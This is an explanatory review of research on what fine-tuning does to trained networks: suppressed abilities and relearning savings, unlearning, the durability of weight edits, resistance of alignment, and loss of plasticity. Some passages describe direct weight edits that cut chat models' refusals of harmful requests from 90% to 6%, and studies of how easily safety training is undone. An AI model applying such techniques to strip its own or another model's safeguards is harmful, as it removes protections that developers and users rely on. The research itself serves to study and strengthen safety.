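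Masip and colleagues distinguish readout misalignment from a loss of capacity, in which a feature comes to overlap with others or becomes weaker relative to them. Later layers can't fully undo a loss of capacity, because they can no longer separate the feature cleanly from the others. If only the readout is misaligned, adjusting the later layers can restore performance. A newly trained probe that succeeds where the model fails would fit readout misalignment, but it wouldn't identify which later computation has gone wrong.

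To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. Du and colleagues did this with pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". While the model read the false statement, they replaced one activation vector with the vector that the true statement produced at the same layer and position. If the answer moved toward "TRUE", the substituted vector carried information that the later layers used.

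They first mapped where this worked in each model. For the Llama models, the maps before and after post-training had correlations of 0.98 or higher. But any model that does this task has to use the city, the country and the end of the prompt, so unrelated models might also have similar maps. The researchers would need to compare Llama with a separately pretrained model to know how much of the similarity was inherited.

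Moving activations between the models gave better evidence. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but moving them the other way often failed. The later layers of the post-trained model could therefore still use the old representation of these facts, but post-training had also added representations that the base model couldn't use.

Even this doesn't prove that the post-trained model normally relies on the old representation. It may have learned a second way to answer the same question and kept the first without using it. Testing this would require removing the old representation from the post-trained model and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

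## Suppressed abilities and how fast they return

A post-trained model can keep an old representation without using it, so an ability that has vanished from its outputs may still be easy to restore. In the relearning test, researchers train a network on an ability it seems to have lost and count the steps until it reaches a chosen score. They do the same with a network that never had the ability. If the first network needs far fewer steps, it has kept something useful from its earlier learning.

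### Measuring savings

The comparison gives a number called savings:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps to learn for the first time).

Suppose a model has stopped producing French and regains it in 50 training steps, while a model that never knew French needs 1,000 to learn it. The savings are 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. Savings of zero mean that the earlier learning no longer helps, and negative savings mean that it slows relearning.

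Regaining an ability within 50 training steps is weak evidence that it survived unless a control network that was never trained on it takes longer, because any network can learn some easy abilities that quickly. The control also has to match the tested network in everything except the ability. A model that once learned French, for example, also learned to write paragraphs and handle accented letters, and those skills could speed up relearning even if its French were gone.

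Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such a control for single facts. The measure goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's research on memory, published in 1885. Zhou taught a 1.5-billion-weight model invented facts, such as that the element of "Myrorak" is "zoridium". For each fact, one version of the model learned it, a control version saw the same name and answer but never together, and a third version learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the versions then trained on the same stream of new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones.

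Relearning took about 0.7 fewer updates in the version that had known the fact than in the control. A new fact took just under 4 updates, so the earlier learning reduced the number of updates needed by about 18%. The version with the wrong answer showed no advantage over the control, which suggests that practice with the question didn't cause the faster relearning.

The forgetting was only partial, though. When relearning began, the version that had known the fact still gave the right answer a higher probability than the control did, so some of the 18% may be a head start. Zhou's main measure subtracts each version's starting level and still shows a smaller but consistent advantage. Larger savings are possible for abilities that take a long time to learn, since this fact takes only four updates.

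### A wrapper around an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argued that fine-tuning often leaves old abilities in place. They trained small transformers to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared once more than "a", so a network could get every answer right on those strings by counting "a" as before and adding 1. Jain and colleagues call a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

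After fine-tuning on this data at a low learning rate, the networks no longer gave the count of "a", but a linear probe could still read it from their activations. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the networks output the count again.

The relearning test supported the same conclusion. Networks that had often counted "b" in pretraining relearned the old task within about 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted it took about 3,000. Control networks that had learned to count "b" but never "a" needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The savings are therefore at least 0.78 for networks that had often counted "b" and about 0.33 for those that rarely had.

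This task was unusually well suited to a wrapper, because adding 1 solved it perfectly. In a related experiment without this shortcut, a higher learning rate did change how the network's attention worked. Whether fine-tuning adds a wrapper or rebuilds the ability seems to depend on which solutions fit the data and how aggressively the network is trained.

Jain and colleagues also tested small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control had never seen a story with a twist. One of the six fine-tuned models makes a particularly fair comparison because it began at the same level as the control:

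| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop writing twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. That makes the difference between 56% and 31% less certain than it looks, since it would be nine stories against five. The loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

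### Fast suppression, slow drift

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an old ability that is intact early in fine-tuning stays intact, following the process for up to 10 million steps. The study used an artificial language in which a symbol expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, for four levels, producing a sentence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like six ways to phrase the same idea. The researchers pretrained small transformers on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six.

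The networks soon stopped producing the removed expansions, but they could still interpret them. When a removed expansion appeared early in a sentence, the networks predicted the rest about as well as they did after a kept one. Their activations were also nearly the same whether the input contained the removed expansion or the kept one. This ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

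Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how weights move under Adam, whose steps are about the size of the learning rate η. If the gradient keeps the same sign, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the sign is random, most of the steps cancel and the weight moves about η√t. With η at 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steps in the same direction or about 10,000 in random directions. With η at 0.00001, it takes 1,000 or about a million.

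If a steady push suppresses the output and random noise erodes the representation, a tenfold lower learning rate should make suppression 10 times slower and erosion 100 times slower. The curves for three learning rates matched this prediction.

In a further test, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression leveled off, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values slowed or prevented the decay. Strong weight decay sped it up by shrinking all the weights away from those values.

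Luo and colleagues then ran the relearning test from many points during training, with a newly initialized network as the control. After suppression but before the representation decayed, the trained network relearned the three upper levels of the language faster than the new network learned them, and the advantage was largest at the top. Higher levels take more data to learn from scratch, about six times as much for each further level.

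The advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued. From the latest starting point, only the top level still came back faster than in a new network, and the other three came back more slowly.

From every starting point, the fine-tuned network relearned the bottom level more slowly than a new network learned it, even when its representation of that level was intact. A new network learns this level in very few steps, while a fine-tuned one has to undo the suppression before it can use any representation that remains. Low or even negative savings therefore don't prove that a representation is gone. The relearning comparison used a single random seed, so the exact times are uncertain, but the slower relearning has a clear mechanism.

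The researchers found a similar order of events in a language model with 34 million weights, which they pretrained on mixed English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from its output within 100 steps. The model later lost the ability to tell a coherent French sentence from one with its words shuffled. French returned almost immediately if retraining began before this second loss, and much more slowly if it began after. The same happened with Turkish.

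In two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the two stages were distinct only in some cases. Fine-tuning removed French by leaving it out of the training data, whereas safety training penalizes or replaces particular answers. Nobody has measured how long the slow stage would take in a large model after safety training.

### What a silent output can hide

Researchers can see exactly where a suppressed feature goes in smaller networks. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The network compressed 16 features into four activations, so the features had to share space. In the main experiment, features A and B used opposite ends of the same direction. The researchers then trained B's output toward zero.

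Each output is a score plus a constant, called a bias, with negative results set to zero. Suppose the score is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.7, both outputs are zero and B seems to be gone. Raising the bias to −0.2 changes the outputs to 0.3 and 0, which makes the difference visible again.

Suppression lowered the AUC for detecting B to 0.505, which is no better than guessing. Restoring B's old bias raised it to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete, since the output detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

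But the part of the network that compresses the input had stayed frozen during suppression, so the hidden signal could not have changed. When Samanta and colleagues trained that part at the same rate as the rest, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to about 0.002. Restoring the bias then gave an AUC of 0.501. Training only the other 15 outputs also weakened B, because its signal interferes with theirs in the shared space. Predictors more flexible than a linear probe could still detect some trace of B.

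Replacing B's score with its absolute value raised the output, but raised it more when only A was present, and the AUC was 0.159. An output that becomes active again is therefore evidence of recovery only if it stays low when the feature is absent.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* has this weakness. In that study, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognize when all the inputs in at least one of several groups, called clauses, were true. They used three methods to erase one clause. Gradient ascent raises the loss on that clause. The task-vector method trains a copy further on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. The table gives the median number of epochs until the network again recognized 80%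 of the erased clause's examples.

| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

The student's weights did not resemble the original's, so the student can serve as a rough never-trained control. Compared with the student's 17 epochs, the savings are 0.59 for gradient ascent and 0.41 for the task vector.

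The 80% threshold counts only correct detections, so a network could reach it in the last column either by recovering the erased clause without any examples of it or by answering "yes" more often.

Kodama and colleagues argue that retraining reverses the erasure, because nearly all of the weight change during recovery lay along the line of the original change. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In an example that satisfies a four-input clause, all four inputs equal 1, so a neuron's weights on those inputs receive the same gradient. Any training on such examples, including erasing or relearning the clause, therefore changes the four weights by equal amounts. The measure also doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further away.

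These experiments can't show how a large model stores a suppressed ability. In the autoencoder, the researchers chose the geometry and knew which single number, a bias, to restore. When they added just one trainable layer, the AUC after restoring the bias was only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. The experiments do show that an output can be suppressed while the information remains, and that further training can make the suppression permanent.

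The best control for testing whether a model has forgotten some training data is a new model trained without those data. Matching outputs don't prove that the data are forgotten, because models that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. For example, the model abx, with weights a and b, computes the same function whenever the product ab is the same, but its response to training depends on the individual values of a and b.

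Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved a general version of this and tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. They removed 20% of the training images, then reused each network's features to classify flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with features from a retrained network and between 75.5% and 89.7% with features from the unlearned ones. They also constructed a case in which, after a tiny share of the data is removed, a retrained model learns a feature the original never had, so an unlearning method would have to learn something new as well as forget to match it.

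### How behavior can return while an edit stays

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues found that further training can bring back a suppressed behavior without reversing the weight change that suppressed it. They edited the weights of five chat models directly, without training, to make them refuse less or answer more briefly. Then they gave the models ordinary further training.

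The edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 61%, undoing 69% of the edit's effect on average, while reinforcement learning left it at 7%. The two kinds of training used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning inherently undoes less of the edit. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples contained refusals, which directly train the model to refuse.

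To check the edit itself, the researchers measured how strongly the weights acted along the edited direction:

recovery = (strength after training − strength after the edit) / (original strength − strength after the edit).

A value of 1 would mean that training had restored the original strength. The average over all 20 runs was 0.004. In the fine-tuning runs where refusal returned, it was 0.010, so training had reversed about 1% of the weight edit and 69% of its effect on behavior.

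A suppressed behavior can return even if the edited weights barely recover, because many weights contribute to it. Suppose a refusal score is the sum of 100 weights, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. An edit sets that weight to 0, and the score falls from 1 to 0. If all 100 weights have the same gradient, training can bring the score back to 1 by adding 0.01 to each. The edited weight has then recovered only 1% of its original value.

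Real models aren't this simple, and another explanation is possible. The strength along a direction sums up the response to every kind of input, and most inputs have nothing to do with harmful requests. A small change in how the model responds to those requests could restore refusal without restoring much of the overall strength. Training changed the edited direction about 2.9 times as much as a random one, but the change had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the pattern the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues didn't trace which parts of the network produced the recovered refusals, so either explanation could be right.

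The result means that finding an edit intact in the weights is no evidence that it still works, and a developer can establish that only by testing the model's behavior.

### Does pretraining pull a model back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general reason why safety training is easy to undo. It claims that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. It distinguishes resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to stay as it is, from rebound, the tendency of models to return faster the further post-training has moved them.

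Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way to compress text. A token that the model predicts with probability 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with probability 1/8 takes three, so better prediction means shorter files. Suppose a model trains on a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and a little new data. Ji and colleagues derive that the new data makes the model compress both older sets less well, with the damage to each inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, compression of the alignment set worsens about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

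The theorem assumes the model trains on all three sets together, but in practice developers train on them one after another. During fine-tuning, the pretraining text produces no gradient, however much of it there was, and its influence survives only in the weights. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a force pulls a fine-tuned model back toward pretraining. It also predicts that the model will compress both older sets worse, which means it forgets them at different speeds rather than returning to pretraining.

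More of the evidence has to come from the experiments. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saved a checkpoint after each third of the data, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. For each pair of checkpoints, they then trained the later one on the earlier one's answers and the earlier one on the later one's. Training the later checkpoint back toward the earlier one gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 when training the second checkpoint back toward the first, and 0.202 in the other direction. The smallest gap was between 0.1719 and 0.1721.

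However, these losses come from different target answers, some of which are easier to predict than others. A loss is roughly the unpredictability of the answers plus the mismatch between the answers and the model. If the first checkpoint's answers had an unpredictability of 0.14 and the second's 0.19, the mismatches would be 0.019 for training back and 0.012 for training forward. Training back would start from the larger mismatch, despite its lower loss. If earlier checkpoints generally gave more predictable answers, all 27 comparisons would favor training back even without a restoring force. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would correct for this.

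The rebound experiments are harder to explain away. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior (positive film reviews or safe answers), then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior performed better at first, but their performance fell faster during the second stage and ended up lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on more text.

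A fast fall can happen without a pull toward pretraining. In the two-weight model with output abx, the product ab changes at a speed proportional to a² + b². When the weights are equal, that sum is 2 at ab = 1 and 6 at ab = 3. For the same error signal, ab therefore changes three times as fast in the network that training has moved further, even though that network has no pretraining data to return to.

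This toy model doesn't explain why the more heavily trained models ended up worse, but the data might. Positive and negative reviews share a subject, a style and a format, so a model that has seen 10,000 positive reviews may have learned most of what it needs to imitate negative ones. One could check this by training models on the same number of neutral reviews before the negative ones. If those models also learned the negative style faster, familiarity with the material would be the better explanation.

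Training data that favor neither behavior would test for a restoring force more cleanly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned chat models on harmless instructions and compared the examples that produced the largest gradients with more typical ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on the large-gradient examples left the model's output probabilities closer to the base model's (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for typical examples) and further from the original chat model's (0.25 against 0.17). Filtering out the large-gradient examples preserved more of the safety training.

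Bach and colleagues interpret this as support for elasticity, but they also found that the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers. Chat models tend to answer at length, so training on these examples works against a habit that post-training created. The large gradients pointed only slightly more toward the base model than those of typical examples. In the final layer of a Llama model, the cosine was 0.104 for the large-gradient examples and 0.102 for typical ones, even when the researchers kept only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most.

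The new training data also explains the edited chat models' behavior better than elasticity does. Chat models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, so a pull toward pretraining should have helped keep refusal suppressed. But refusal returned when the training data contained a few refusals, so the models moved toward what the new examples rewarded. Unedited models trained on the same data refused 94% of harmful requests, slightly more than before. This isn't a direct test of elasticity, because the edit wasn't itself a stage of training.

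## How much a trained network can still learn

The relearning test measures how quickly a network regains an old ability. Earlier training also affects a network's plasticity, which is how well it learns things it has never seen. Loss of plasticity, a decline in this ability during training, differs from forgetting because a network can keep all its old abilities and still be slow to learn new ones.

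### How to measure plasticity

Researchers measure plasticity by teaching copies of a network something new:

1. Save the network at several points in its training.
2. Train a copy from each point on the same new task, for the same number of steps.
3. Record how the loss falls, both on the training examples and on new ones.
4. Train a fresh network with random weights in the same way.
5. Discard the copies, so that the test doesn't affect the main training run.

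If later copies learn more slowly than earlier ones, the network is losing plasticity. If they also learn more slowly than the fresh network, a developer who cares only about the new task would do better to train the fresh one.

There are several ways to turn a learning curve into a number. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, use the share of the loss that k training steps remove:

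k-step gain = (loss before − average loss after k steps) / loss before.

Another measure is the area under the loss curve, which is smaller if the loss falls sooner. The two measures can disagree. Suppose one copy's loss falls steadily from 6 to 3 and another's from 4 to 3. The second copy has the smaller area, because its average loss is 3.5 instead of 4.5, but its gain is only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the first. What a network already knew lowers its starting loss, which makes the area smaller but doesn't increase the gain.

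A network can fail to fit the training examples, or it can memorize them but fail on new ones. Liu and Mou (2026) tested for both failures in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* To test fitting, they gave images random labels, which a network can only memorize, and drew new labels for each task. A small network's training accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

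One test of generalization used a cipher whose rule changed with each task and scored a small language model on text it hadn't trained on. The model's score fell to 20% after 50 tasks. We would also need its scores on the training text to know whether it failed to generalize or failed to learn the training examples in the first place, since a network that can't fit its training examples will usually fail on new ones too.

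### Language models that learn Vietnamese

Most studies of plasticity used small networks and artificial tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used natural text and models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. Each model went through up to 48 of these cycles, with newly sampled text each time, for a total of up to about 1.9 trillion tokens.

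After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured the area under its loss curve on new Vietnamese text. The main run never included Vietnamese.

At first, learning other languages helped. The area shrank by more than 1.5% in the largest model and by 0.5% in the model with 53 million weights. But in every model the area eventually began to grow, right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights.

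To locate these turning points more precisely, the researchers also tested the models partway through each cycle. The results depended on which language a model had just seen, since English made Vietnamese easier to learn and Japanese made it harder. They therefore kept only the tests after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects. The turning points roughly followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269,

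where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning begins to worsen. Doubling the size of a model delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. A model with 1 billion weights would reach it after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. These are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested, and two of the eight models fit the line less well.

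After the turning point, a model may still learn Vietnamese at least as well as a fresh one. The study compares each model with itself after the first cycle, when it had already seen 40 billion tokens. A comparison with fresh models would show whether the loss of plasticity ever outweighs the benefit of knowing other languages.

The learning rate may also matter. The researchers chose it by training fresh models on English, and a rate that suits a fresh model may be too low for one whose weights have grown. Pawlak's image classifiers recovered from a bad start when training resumed at a higher rate, so tuning the rate again for each copy would be a useful control.

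### Why longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

A better base model is not always better after fine-tuning, although developers usually assume it will be. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a counterexample in OLMo-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

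The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions didn't. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on science questions. It did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

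They attribute the effect to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as they train. To test this, they pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise increased its prediction error. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to longer-trained models.

The damage from fine-tuning can outweigh the benefit of more pretraining. Near a minimum with curvature c, moving the weights a distance d raises the loss by about ½cd². Suppose more pretraining lowers the base loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises the curvature from 2 to 4. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.3, it adds 0.09 to the first loss and 0.18 to the second, so the model with more pretraining ends at 3.13 and the other at 3.09. A smaller change to the weights would do less damage, but it might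 not be enough to learn the new task.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat catastrophic overtraining as a form of plasticity loss. They point out that their formula puts the turning point for a model with 1 billion weights at 1.8 trillion tokens, close to where OLMo-1B began to get worse. But a sensitive network changes too easily, which is almost the opposite of being unable to learn. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining reduced its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning, an ability it already had, but not its score on the new task. The agreement between the two studies may therefore be a coincidence.

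The learning rate during pretraining may cause the sensitivity. As in the two-weight model, a lower rate lets the weights settle in more sharply curved places. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes overtraining to this rise in curvature as developers lower the rate late in pretraining. The Vietnamese experiment kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, so a falling rate can't explain its results. This is another reason to treat the two effects separately.

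How a model moves from pretraining to fine-tuning also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that changing gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, rather than switching abruptly, reduced the damage from overtraining. Mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data throughout also reduced it. Whether a checkpoint is "overtrained" therefore depends on how a developer fine-tunes it. Kwok and colleagues suggest that overfitting to the pretraining text could also explain why some of their longest-trained language models were less stable during fine-tuning.

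### Do sudden changes exaggerate the problem?

Many plasticity experiments replace the whole task at once, for example by giving every image a new random label, but real data usually change more slowly. Liu and Mou therefore repeated such experiments with gradual transitions. For the digits, they moved the old labels step by step toward equal probabilities for all ten digits, then toward the new labels. For the cipher, they replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

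With abrupt changes, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 digit tasks and 12 cipher tasks. Splitting each change into two steps helped somewhat, and with 50 small steps per change, performance stayed nearly perfect. The abrupt tests therefore exaggerate how quickly a network would lose plasticity if its data changed slowly.

It is less clear why gradual changes help. Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent can follow a good solution as the loss gradually changes. But the proof assumes that each change only stretches or rotates the loss landscape, so an equally good solution always exists nearby. New random labels don't guarantee a nearby solution. The digit networks also passed through a stage in which every label was equally likely, which may have erased some of their memorized answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cipher experiment had no such stage. Any comparison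 also has to match total training steps, since the intermediate tasks provide extra practice.

Plasticity loss can also occur without sudden changes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The model with 27 million weights fell below its performance on the first Vietnamese test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

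### Warning signs inside the network

Training a copy at every checkpoint is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper signs that a network is losing plasticity. Four common ones are:

- *Inactive units.* A hidden unit that hardly responds to any input contributes little. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count a unit as inactive if its average activation is at most 1% of its layer's average.
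- *Large weights.* The same update changes a large weight by a smaller fraction, so growing weights could slow learning.
- *Low effective rank.* This measures how many directions a layer's activations use. If they vary equally along four directions, the effective rank is 4, and if one direction dominates, it is close to 1.
- *Unhelpful attention.* A head may spread its attention almost evenly over the text or fix it on very few tokens.

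Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked inactive units, weight size and attention in their language models, but none of the three followed plasticity reliably. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became inactive. The model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity, even though its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Average weight size grew in the 53-million-weight model while learning was still improving, and it shrank in the 106-million-weight model for twelve cycles after learning had begun to worsen.

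In *Local Redundancy*, Cheng (2026) tested similar signs on an image classifier that learned 3,000 tasks in sequence, each of which was to separate two object classes. Any measure that steadily rises or falls will seem to predict a steady decline in accuracy, so Cheng first removed the overall trend from the accuracies. The correlation with accuracy on the next ten tasks was then 0.03 for inactive units, 0.05 for weight size and 0.07 for distance from the starting weights. Some pairs of classes are much harder to separate than others, which limits how well any measure could predict accuracy, but these correlations are too weak to guide a decision about one network.

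### Why a healthy-looking network can be stuck

Wang and colleagues proved that effective rank can be high in a network that can't learn at all. One of their examples is a network with a ReLU hidden layer and output weights that are all zero. Of the 100 possible inputs, 98 each activate a different hidden unit, and the other two activate none. The effective rank is 98 out of a possible 100.

Suppose the correct output is 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and 0 for the rest. The network already gives the right answer for the first 98 inputs. For the last two, no hidden unit is active, so changing the output weights has no effect. Changing the hidden weights has no effect either, because the output weights are zero. Every gradient is zero, so the network never improves.

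A classification example shows that this can happen even when every input activates some units. With four inputs, two in class A and two in class B, a hidden unit might have these activations:

| | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This unit's activations add up to 1 for each class, so giving it a larger output weight would help one class exactly as much as it hurts the other. If every unit is balanced in this way and the output weights start at zero, the gradient over the full dataset is zero. Random batches could break the balance, so this network is stuck only when it trains on all the data at once.

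If we swapped the labels of A₂ and B₁, the activations would add up to 1.5 and 0.5, and the network could start learning. The effective rank would be the same, because it depends only on the activations. No measure that ignores the labels can distinguish the two cases. The examples show that a high rank can't guarantee that a network will learn a particular task. They are artificial, and Wang and colleagues don't suggest that ordinary training often produces such networks.

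### Measuring the gradient instead

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimization readiness, which uses the gradient g on the new task:

readiness = (|g|² / loss) × (|g|² / (|g|² + noise)).

The first factor is large when the gradient is strong relative to the remaining loss. The second is close to 1 when different batches give similar gradients. For example, if |g|² is 4, the loss is 2 and the noise is 12, the readiness is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Reducing the noise to 4 would double it. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, the gain from one step is provably at least proportional to readiness.

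To test the measure, they trained small networks on long sequences of tasks and saved many checkpoints. They then checked how often each measure correctly identified which of two checkpoints would achieve the larger gain on a new task in 100 steps:

| Measure | Slowly changing regression task | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of activations | 70.4% | 87.3% |
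| Number of curved directions in the loss | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. The low score for active units may be partly due to ties, which count as errors.

Readiness has a large advantage because it uses the new task's labels and gradients, which comes close to trying the task. The exact formula seems to matter less. In another test, on pictures of clothing, readiness correctly predicted the better checkpoint for a single step 97.1% of the time, and the squared gradient alone was right 96.5% of the time. The regression networks had only two hidden layers of five units each, and nobody has yet tested the measure on a large language model.

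A developer who doesn't know the next task can use Cheng's local redundancy, which estimates how many different labelings a network could begin to fit with one small update to its weights. Computing it exactly is impractical, so Cheng uses a lower bound. He generates images of random shapes, draws a label for each from the network's own predictions, and measures the average squared gradient.

In the test with pairs of object classes, local redundancy correlated with later accuracy more strongly than the other measures compared, but the correlation was only 0.09. It was more useful for choosing among checkpoints of a small model that forecasts time series. The checkpoint with the highest local redundancy reached an average loss of 0.1937 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.1952 for the one with the lowest pretraining loss. Choosing checkpoints by a short trial run on the new task worked better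 than either, with an average loss of 0.1918.

Wang and colleagues' argument also applies to local redundancy, because local redundancy ignores the real labels. Their 100-input network would have large gradients for random labels on the first 98 inputs, so it would look plastic even though it can't learn the task. High local redundancy was also associated with more forgetting in Cheng's experiment, so selecting for it may produce a model that forgets more easily.

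### How the starting weights affect fine-tuning

Pretraining can affect which solution a network finds as well as how quickly it learns. Anguita and colleagues worked out how this effect depends on the starting weights in a two-layer linear network. Each input feature has a first-layer weight a and a second-layer weight b, and the feature's effect on the output is ab. The full model has a positive and a negative copy of each pair. Before fine-tuning, they reset the second-layer weights to a chosen size.

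The two-weight example from earlier shows that the layers' relative size affects how much fine-tuning changes a pretrained feature. Suppose pretraining has to reach ab = 2. A network that starts at (a, b) = (2, 0.5) ends at about (2.149, 0.931), and one that starts at (0.5, 2) ends at about (0.931, 2.149), so both compute the same function. If we then reset b to zero and fine-tune until ab = 1, a² − b² stays constant during fine-tuning. In the first network, a rises from 2.149 to 2.197 (2%), so the network reuses its feature almost unchanged. In the second, a has to rise from 0.931 to 1.234 (33%), which is a substantial change to the feature.

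With many features and little data, many solutions fit equally well. Anguita and colleagues proved that fine-tuning chooses the one with the smallest total penalty, and that the starting weights determine the penalty. They describe four regimes:

| Regime | What fine-tuning favors | Conditions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse without refinement | Features that were strong in pretraining, with little adaptation | Small starting weights, with the first layer larger than the second |
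| New feature learning | A few features, whether or not pretraining used them | First layer much smaller than the second, which is reset to near zero |
| No benefit from pretraining | Many features with small effects, whether or not pretraining used them | Large starting weights, or a second layer reset to a large size |
| Reuse with refinement | A few features, with some preference for pretrained ones | Small starting weights, with the layers' relative size between the first two cases |

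No choice of starting weights gives both the strongest preference for pretrained features and the strongest preference for using few features. The best compromise depends on the new task. Making the first layer smaller hurt performance when the task needed all the features used in pretraining, but helped when it needed only a tenth of them, because the network could leave the rest unused.

The researchers tested these predictions by pretraining ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs, then fine-tuning it to distinguish the other two. They repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. As predicted, the fine-tuned networks generalized better when the earlier layers started with smaller weights, and worse when all the weights started larger.

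However, ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, so shrinking a layer's weights also makes each update larger relative to them. Part of the improvement could come from faster learning in the early layers. After fine-tuning, the activations in the last layer used fewer directions but still overlapped with the pretrained ones, which fits the regime of reuse with refinement. The theory relies on conservation laws that AdamW breaks, so its predictions for large language models are uncertain.

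### What monkeys can learn in a day

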